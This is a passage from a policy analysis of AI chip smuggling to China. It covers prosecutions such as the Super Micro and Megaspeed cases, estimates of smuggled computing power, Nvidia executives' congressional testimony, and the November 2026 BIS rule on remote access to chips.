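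A change in policy has also complicated their case. On the day prosecutors announced it, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, as Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes. The new policy doesn't excuse earlier unlicensed exports, but it may make it harder to persuade a jury that the same chips were a grave danger. The judge ordered the government to produce internal White House communications about its China policy, but he withdrew that demand in June 2026 and postponed the trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports.

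The Super Micro case involves far more hardware. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that two insiders ran the scheme with a broker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the server maker, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. They allegedly had a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers in its own name for customers in China, then have them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped on.

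Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often describe all of them as smuggled, but the indictment alleges only that "most of the servers" were diverted, which would mean more than $1.25 billion worth. Prosecutors gave a specific figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China.

The defendants also allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, then reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Smugglers were already known to deceive inspectors. In written testimony to the House science committee in 2025, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers copied serial numbers onto other machines before inspections. An inspector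 who only counts servers and reads labels can't detect either trick. Switching on a random sample of the machines would at least expose replicas that don't work.

Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, the broker, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists all four). His sentencing is set for September 8, 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers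 knew nothing of the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it doesn't prove Liaw's role or establish how many servers reached China.

The 750 servers never reached China. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* sets out the allegations against Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. In October 2023 English ordered the servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, for about $170 million. The order was supposedly for a company in Thailand, and he certified that the servers weren't going to China. He paid more than $20 million in January 2024, then asked the seller to include Zheng and Kelly in its emails about a compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was Chinese and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied in. The chip manufacturer couldn't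 verify the Thai customer, and the sale collapsed. English's order for another 500 servers, in the name of a different Thai company, also failed.

So ordinary checks can stop a very large order, but the defendants in this case were careless outsiders. If the Super Micro allegations are true, Liaw and Chang worked for the seller and could help prepare the documents its compliance staff wanted to see.

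Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, allegedly sent more than $300 million in servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). One purchase order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. Soon after they arrived in Kuala Lumpur, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. The shipments date from 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, but agents did not arrest Lui until October 2026.

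In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). GZERO Media puts the shipment at 74 servers worth roughly $40 million. It adds that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave customer inspections to local salespeople, who have an incentive to complete the sale.

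Smaller American cases involve hundreds of chips or a few thousand. Four people charged in Florida in November 2025 allegedly used a front company, Janford Realtor, to export Nvidia chips and ten HP supercomputers (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). In January 2026, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty to conspiracy over chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*).

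### Traces in public records

Investigators outside government can look for smuggled chips without waiting for an indictment. A study by C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks, draws on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records.

The Chinese records show that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. They bought the chips as line items in much larger contracts, through companies with no evident credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense industry. Fifty-six chips would fill seven ordinary AI servers, too few to train a leading model. But a weapons laboratory may not need to train one, and military research was the threat BIS described in 2022.

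In the trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, close to the price of a single server in Lui's purchase order. The total is about half of 1 percent of what Company-1 bought from Super Micro.

C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and it believes its findings almost certainly understate the trade. If a smuggler declares Nvidia chips as generic computer parts, as in the Gatekeeper allegations, a search for Nvidia chips won't find them. The study therefore provides good evidence about who buys the chips and which countries they pass through, but very little about volume.

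C4ADS also found possible ties to China among the owners of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Hidden Chinese ownership could bring a company under the 2023 headquarters test. But importing servers into Southeast Asia is not smuggling in itself, so the $4.6 billion should not be counted in a total of diverted chips.

### Estimates of the total

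Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. That month, the best guess of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China that year, or plausibly the low thousands (CNAS 2023). Allen heard from industry sources that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024.

Later estimates are hundreds of times higher. Some count chips, and others convert them to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains this method. One H100-equivalent is about 15,800 TPP. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as roughly two and a half H100s, so a few smuggled B200s can provide more computing power than a larger batch of old chips.

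| Estimate | What it counts | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips, 2024 only | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents, through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents, through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, using ranges for both. Dealers may exaggerate to reporters, and chips that one dealer sells to another may be counted twice, both of which would raise the estimate. Omitting buyers who arrange their own smuggling would lower it. CNAS warned readers to treat the result as a distribution of possible outcomes, not a count.

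The ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria projected the CNAS estimate for 2024 into 2025, so any error in that estimate carries over into his.

Epoch AI made two separate estimates and blended them. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted or went missing in 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may have ended up outside China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming in its central case that about a quarter of all smuggling has been detected.

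A rough version of the sum shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that three-quarters of the 141,000 H100-equivalents in the Super Micro case reached China, along with half of the 111,000 that Megaspeed allegedly couldn't account for and all 30,000 or so from smaller cases. Epoch treats reporting as about 80 percent accurate. Then:

(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch's own simulation, which draws each input from a range thousands of times, gives a median of 530,000. The same rough sum would give about 1.5 million if only 10 percent of smuggling had come to light, and about 190,000 if 80 percent had. The case files can't show what the true share is, and Epoch based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

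Epoch has a reasonable argument for assuming that chip smuggling is detected more often than, say, drug smuggling: when agents catch a repeat offender, they also learn about earlier shipments. The Lui indictment, which came five months after Epoch published, is an example. At the price in Lui's purchase order, $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 H100s in servers of eight. That adds substantially to the known cases but is still a small part of the several hundred thousand chips that Epoch supposes nobody has found.

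Two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. Most of the Super Micro allegations have yet to go before a jury, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

For its second estimate, Epoch used CNAS's method of multiplying the number of dealers by sales per dealer, and assumed 20 to 200 dealers in 2025. It allowed for much larger sales that spring. Demand for smuggled chips rose after the United States began requiring a license in April for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips entered China between April and July. Epoch increased the result to account for chips that bypass the dealers and got a median of 700,000. Some of these chips are probably in the servers described in the Super Micro indictment, so Epoch blended the two estimates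 instead of adding them.

The three modern estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and half of Epoch's method also follows CNAS.

Customs statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because smugglers have good reason to hide cargo when it leaves Malaysia and much less reason once it reaches China. At the ratio of price to computing power in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may not reflect chip smuggling, because countries often record the same trade differently, especially when goods only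 pass through a port, and the figures include ordinary servers. But the figures cover just one route, so on balance they make the lowest estimates of total smuggling harder to believe.

### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

Epoch AI reports that the alleged cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of the computing power that China had bought legally or made itself. That puts the legal and domestic supply at about 1.2 million. Adding Epoch's central estimate of smuggling gives the share:

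660,000 ÷ (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 35 percent

The smuggled chips total about 10.4 billion TPP (total processing performance, the measure used in the export rules). They would make up about 19 percent of China's AI chips at the low end of Epoch's range and 57 percent at the high end, which would make smuggling China's largest source. Using ChinaTalk's central figure, the share is 27 percent. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

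CNAS estimated much lower shares, with medians of 10 percent for computing power suited to training models and 6 percent for computing power suited to running them. Its estimates cover only what China acquired in 2024, before B200s arrived in quantity, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Even if smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, they may provide less than a third of its ability to train leading models. Epoch's central estimate of the smuggled total is about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. But a developer that owns its chips can connect them in a few huge data centers, while smuggled chips go to many different buyers, some of whom ordered only a few hundred, and Nvidia won't repair them. The biggest schemes, however, involved large numbers of whole servers, which are much easier to assemble into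 a useful cluster.

Smuggling may have fallen since. Prosecutors have broken up several networks, and Chinese companies can now seek H200s through licensed sales. But the B200's performance is far above the limit for those sales, so buyers who want the best chips still have a reason to smuggle.

### Huang's admission

The Taiwanese defendants allegedly used forklifts and shipping containers to smuggle AI servers. Through 2025, Huang denied that there was evidence of diversion and argued that AI servers, some of which weigh several thousand pounds, were too big to smuggle. In November 2025, an Nvidia spokesman told reporters that the complexity of data centers made smuggling "extremely difficult and risky", according to Maruccia.

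On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It was the first time he had said so in public, according to an NPR report cited in NextShark's *Jensen Huang says for first time Nvidia chips get smuggled to China* (2026). He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

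That description fits the Super Micro allegations, in which the servers had changed hands twice before they left for China. But a chip designer can see further down the supply chain than Huang suggested. In the 750-server case, the chip manufacturer looked beyond the server maker and checked the supposed user in Thailand, and the failed check helped stop the sale.

Huang also told senators that he first suspected diversion "around 2025", according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about the evidence when it was already on the front page of The New York Times (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). By 2025 newspapers had published interviews with dealers who were selling the chips, which weakens any defense Huang could make that he had only a suspicion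 and no evidence.

Huang acknowledged that smuggling happens without admitting that Nvidia had committed a violation. He said he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would send them to China. But "knowledge" under the EAR doesn't require certainty, and his acknowledgment will make it harder for Nvidia to argue that it had no reason to look closely at a doubtful buyer.

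## What does the Megaspeed case show about enforcement?

Megaspeed International, a data center company in Singapore, imported billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware while US agents were investigating whether it was passing chips to China. Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025, and the Commerce Department added it to the Entity List about 17 months later. Prosecutors have announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. The case is therefore weak evidence about smuggling, but it shows in unusual detail how a seller and two government departments responded to their suspicions.

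### From the first sales to the "no sell" list

Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created Megaspeed as an offshore unit in 2023. Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang) took a controlling stake that year, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. The $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed had imported by November 2025 included about 136,000 processors, according to Bloomberg's analysis of customs data, summarized by Crypto News Navigator.

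Megaspeed built data centers to serve Chinese clients, including the internet company Alibaba. Renting them computing power wasn't in itself illegal, so investigators had to show either that chips had gone to China or that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent. Nvidia said it had confirmed that Megaspeed was based in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders.

Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. That September, US officials visited a data center belonging to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and found some chips still in boxes, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, a summary of New York Times reporting. The officials suspected that the chips might go to China but had no firm proof. Unused chips earn a cloud company nothing, so the boxes were a fair reason for suspicion, though a construction delay could also explain them.

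Commerce and Justice described the next steps in a joint statement on November 16, 2026, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out in order. In June 2025, a month after Commerce requested its sales records, Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The departments did not give Nvidia's reason for the listing or the result of the inspection.

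### Nvidia's contacts with BIS and its count of the chips

Most of what is known about the following months comes from unnamed officials. In late summer 2025, after Singapore police had questioned Alice Huang and barred her from leaving the country, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask whether BIS was involved. It was not, according to *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. Teter also asked the investigators for a meeting and wrote that Kessler had permitted the contact. They declined. Some feared a meeting could compromise the case because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang's Alleged Spy*.

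Bloomberg's sources said BIS staff then had to send requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, and could not mention Megaspeed in external communications. Commerce says Kessler never ordered anyone to share information with Nvidia and told the agents to handle the case by the book. Both accounts could be true. Nvidia says it contacts officials to answer their questions, pass on what it has learned in the field and ask for guidance.

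Meanwhile, Nvidia was checking Megaspeed's hardware. Its staff visited 12 data centers in three countries, and the company sent inventory counts to BIS. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg compared the counts with customs data and found that they left out about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips recorded there. Nvidia replied in December that it had checked additional warehouses containing the missing hardware, but it declined to say how many chips it found. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

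The undercount is better evidence than the anonymous accounts of phone calls, because others can check trade records. It doesn't prove that any chip reached China, and a seller that kept poor records of its partners' sales could innocently make the same mistake. But Nvidia could not reliably rule out diversion with a count that missed so many chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate includes an allowance for Megaspeed's missing hardware, so a full count of the hardware in the warehouses would narrow that estimate too.

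It is also unclear when Megaspeed stopped receiving Nvidia chips. Nvidia says it cut off all sales and shipments to the company in June 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Yet Malaysian trade records show that in November 2025 Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors, then Nvidia's most advanced. They were worth about $787 million, or 17 percent of everything it had imported since 2023. Server makers may have been filling older orders, or Nvidia's cutoff may not have covered every buyer in the group. Chris McGuire, a former export control official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether it applied to Megaspeed's subsidiaries, RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports.

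Nvidia's other statements add to the confusion. In November 2025 it said it had asked the government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed, and that officials had said no. Around August 2026, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. That publicity began in October 2025, four months after the "no sell" listing.

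### From the Justice Department to the Entity List

In late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its Megaspeed investigation. Bloomberg's sources said BIS had made no progress since then, although it had enough evidence to continue. Justice normally joins a BIS case that becomes criminal, but officials thought the transfer of this case was unusual. Commerce investigators had spent months on it and could have used administrative measures, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*. The New York Times, which first reported the officials' concern, did not establish that Nvidia's contact caused the transfer.

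Singapore's police held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help to trace server shipments, but two people familiar with the case told reporters that the US gave little. Megaspeed says that Singapore has since closed its investigation without acting against the company. It also says that inspections by US and Malaysian authorities, and by Nvidia, found no violations.

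In November 2026 Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, whom some US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the accusation groundless, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk. Jensen Huang says he gave her no confidential information, and Nvidia says Teter didn't know of the relationship when he called Kessler. The relationship matters for enforcement mainly because it gives investigators another reason to find out why Nvidia contacted BIS.

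On November 23, Commerce added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for license applications. BIS cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing products, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Shipments already in transit had a 30-day grace period.

McGuire argued that the listing would do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia chips. TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan, and Commerce had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate worldwide rule already brings the most advanced chips under the EAR. That is a good answer to McGuire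 for the chips the rule covers. The November rule had also just required licenses to sell such chips to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and the listing makes Commerce much more likely to refuse one to Megaspeed. Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker foreign-made chips without a license.

### What the December hearings established

House leaders privately interviewed Huang on December 1 and Teter on December 2. According to the transcript, Huang said he learned of the "no sell" listing only afterwards and didn't know the reason for it. KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that he also said site visits had found no evidence of smuggling. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, found it hard to believe that Huang, as chief executive, hadn't known, given how much Megaspeed was buying.

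Huang named Teter as the person responsible for decisions about Megaspeed. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter told lawmakers that "it really wasn't him". Meeks concluded that nobody was in charge of export compliance. Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, agreed that the controls had been inadequate but also said Teter gave detailed accounts of customers and their ties to the Chinese government. If both men are right, Nvidia had useful information about its customers but no clear rule about who had to act on it.

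Lawmakers' summaries should be read with some caution. Meeks said Huang had admitted under oath on December 1 that some chips had been diverted. The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) quotes a passage from the transcript in which Huang said only that he had seen reports and understood that Nvidia's legal and finance teams investigated them. He was more definite at the public Senate Banking Committee hearing two days later. Huang also told the House that he routinely deleted his messages. The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records, according to Hendrix.

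Nvidia's fullest answer is Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would investigate and cooperate with any government inquiry. He described an existing global team that evaluates sales and looks for red flags, and announced a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. He also cited new software meant to help detect smuggling, and said no company could stop smuggling alone. The new posts would answer Meeks's complaint if the people who hold them can stop a sale. Huang didn't explain why Nvidia had stopped trusting Megaspeed in June 2025.

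Commerce says BIS enforces the rules strictly and that its own monitoring uncovered the suspicious activity at Megaspeed. In the joint statement, it also cited 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations and an eighteen-fold increase in penalties compared with the Biden administration. None of this explains why it took so long to list Megaspeed.

Senators can ask Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that question on December 17. He has agreed to appear at a public hearing of the Banking Committee, which authorized a subpoena on December 3 in case he doesn't, according to CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*.

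### What a chip seller owes regulators

The EAR encourages companies to disclose violations but does not generally require them to report a customer they distrust. A seller must not proceed with a sale if it knows a violation is about to occur, and it must not mislead BIS during an investigation. If it learns that something important it told BIS has changed, it must correct the record. So Nvidia could lawfully put Megaspeed on a private list without announcing it, but sending investigators an undercount could be more serious. Whether the undercount broke the law would depend on what Nvidia said the count covered, what it knew, and whether it corrected the figures with BIS as well as with reporters.

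A private ban binds only the company that adopts it. Other chip designers, distributors and resellers may never hear of it, while an Entity Listing warns all of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026) notes that Nvidia publicly defended Megaspeed's dealings as routine even after putting it on the "no sell" list. Anyone relying on those statements would have been less suspicious of Megaspeed than Nvidia's own staff were.

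Bank reporting rules offer a possible model. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, and the law shields them from lawsuits over those reports. A chip seller has less incentive to report a suspicious customer, because recording its doubts creates evidence that it had reason to doubt earlier sales too. A reporting duty with similar protection would reduce that problem. But it could also bring BIS many overcautious reports, which its analysts would have to sort using their current spreadsheets, so the duty should probably apply only to large orders.

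The purchase size at which a duty applies would matter a great deal. In January 2026, according to Semafor, officials drafting terms for H200 sales to China wanted sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, while Nvidia wanted to raise the threshold to tens of thousands. An order as large as Megaspeed's GB300 imports in November 2025 would have fallen below a threshold of 20,000 chips. BIS says such negotiations over license conditions are routine.

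### Why the listing took 17 months

Prosecutors may want Commerce's BIS to delay listing a company, because a public finding by another agency can complicate a criminal case, but every month without a listing may let more chips through. Justice can ask BIS to wait, but it doesn't control the Entity List. Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay in listing Megaspeed. He said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had backed the listing "for months", according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). A majority of the interdepartmental committee can add a company, but in practice support from other departments was not enough.

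The criminal investigation explains only part of the delay. Justice asked for the pause in late 2025, months after BIS agents had inspected Megaspeed. Secrecy can't have been a strong reason to wait, because the agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive and newspapers reported the investigation that October. Commerce listed the company while the criminal case was still open, so the listing and the case could evidently proceed together.

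The wider freeze on Entity List additions better explains the delay during most of 2026. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that the government was also holding off on other companies, including the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. But the freeze began only in October 2025, so it doesn't explain the first four months after Nvidia's "no sell" listing.

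Nvidia's influence may have contributed, and Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether it did, but the public evidence shows only that Nvidia had access to officials, not that it controlled their decision. The timing suggests that Commerce finally acted because of the publicity. It acted two weeks after the scandal broke, while senators were pushing a bill that would have forced it to decide within 30 days, and it announced no new evidence against Megaspeed.

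## Can Chinese companies use restricted chips in data centers abroad?

A Chinese company can use an H200 without bringing it into China. It can buy the chip through a foreign subsidiary and run it in a country such as Malaysia, or it can rent someone else's chip. BIS has required a license for the purchase since 2023. Renting did not require one until November 2026, as almost everyone outside BIS read the rules.

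Developers can easily use data centers in other countries. Engineers in Beijing can control servers in Malaysia remotely, sending the training data once and getting back a file of weights. A trillion weights at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Training data can be much larger, but it can be carried on hard drives by plane. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each, holding 4.8 petabytes in all, to train models on about 300 servers that their employer had rented there.

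### Buying through a subsidiary

Under the 2022 rules, the license requirement depended mainly on where a chip was going, so a Shenzhen company's Singapore subsidiary could order chips for delivery in Singapore without a license. In October 2023, the US closed this gap with a headquarters test, which also covers buyers whose ultimate parent company is based in China. Sellers therefore have to find out who ultimately owns the buyer, which is harder when there are two holding companies in between.

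The requirement's status became unclear in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule had expanded a license requirement for about 40 countries into a worldwide one, so the older requirements were now part of text that BIS had said it would not enforce. A cautious seller would assume that the 2023 rules still applied, but others could argue that a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary needed no license until BIS wrote a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the confusion to uncertainty about whether parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that had only restated earlier BIS guidance were still valid.

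BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied to such subsidiaries. It created no new duty, so anyone who had sold to such a buyer in the preceding year may already have violated the requirement. BIS can impose a civil penalty even on a seller that honestly misread the notice, though prosecutors would struggle to prove that the seller broke the law willfully.

There is no reliable count of the chips that overseas subsidiaries bought in that year. Customs records name the importer but not its ultimate parent, and a seller that thought it needed no license had nothing to file. Megaspeed's imports show how fast chips can arrive. In November 2025 it imported 17,544 GB300 processors, which score about 54,000 TPP each and together match the total TPP of about 60,000 H200s. Nvidia says Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, so these may not have been subsidiary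 purchases. But if one company in the region could import that many in a month, subsidiaries could have bought a large number during a year of doubt about the headquarters test.

### Renting from someone else

As BIS tightened its chip controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review. Much of the new capacity served Chinese customers. The Straits Times reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that data centers in the region could lawfully provide computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until November 16, 2026.

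In January 2009, before the AI boom, BIS advised that such services were outside the EAR. It reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The advice made sense in 2009, when a typical cloud customer was running a website.

Press reports describe two deals in which Chinese companies rented restricted chips abroad without needing to smuggle them. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, in a Jakarta data center. An Indonesian telecoms company had bought the servers. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent had gained access to about 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese company with a data center in Osaka. At 36,000 TPP per chip,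 the Jakarta deal comes to about 83 million TPP, equivalent to roughly 5,200 H200s, and the Osaka deal to about 540 million TPP, equivalent to roughly 34,000 H200s.

The best available figure for how much computing power Chinese firms get by renting chips abroad is an upper limit. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that the United States will have about six times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms can use from all sources. The ratio would rise to twelve if Washington enforced its controls on rental and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licenses for China. If the American total stayed the same, these measures would halve Chinese firms' computing power. Rental therefore accounts for at most half of their supply, and presumably a good deal less, since that half also includes smuggled chips and licensed H200s.

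### How the November 2026 rule works

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on November 19. Companies must already comply, though BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may change the rule. According to the Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS now treats remote access as a form of diversion that raises the same policy concerns as shipping servers to China.

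A company that sells AI servers to a data center in Johor, Malaysia, for example, needs a license if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, Chinese-headquartered companies with access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the sum of the chips' TPP scores. BIS adds up what all the Chinese customers can use, so ten startups with modest contracts can together put a data center over the limit. The rule also counts companies from other D:5 countries, but only Chinese customers matter in practice.

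An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two buildings. BIS counts "linked data centers" together if their operator has networked them to share work and data as a unified whole, and a digital link is enough. The requirement applies to data centers in any foreign country, so it covers Osaka as well as Johor. It also applies to chips built into foreign-made servers, however small the American share of the finished product.

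No license exceptions are available, but BIS will review applications case by case. This policy is formally more lenient than the one for sales, because BIS presumes denial when a Chinese company applies to buy B200s but not when a data center applies to rent the same chips to that company. How much the rule restricts access therefore depends heavily on how many licenses BIS grants.

A Johor data center with no Chinese customers today can receive its servers without this particular license, but the seller must warn it that a later change of use may need one. If the data center then starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, its operator must get a license, even if it took no part in importing the chips. BIS calls the change of use a "transfer (in-country)", a term the EAR already applied to a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country. The agency claims authority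 over the rental service on the basis that renting the hardware to a new kind of customer changes its use.

WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of this. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it explicit power over cloud access, which suggests the agency thought it might need a new law. The argument from a change of use seems fairly strong for chips that an operator bought, with the warning attached, after the rule took effect. It seems weaker for chips installed years earlier, because it requires a broader reading of the word "transfer".

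Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS took 62 days on average to process an application in 2025, so an operator that applies after mid-December may well miss the deadline because of processing time alone. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that this duty applies to a "significant volume" of computing, which the rule doesn't define, though 12 million TPP is the natural reading. WilmerHale adds that BIS didn't identify which prohibition an existing data center would be violating. BIS can't remove chips already installed in a data center in Johor, but it can deny the operator the next generation, which is a serious threat to a company that rents out the latest hardware.

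### The threshold in chips

BIS gave the limit only in TPP. Dividing 12 million by a chip's score gives the number of chips:

| Chip | TPP each | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

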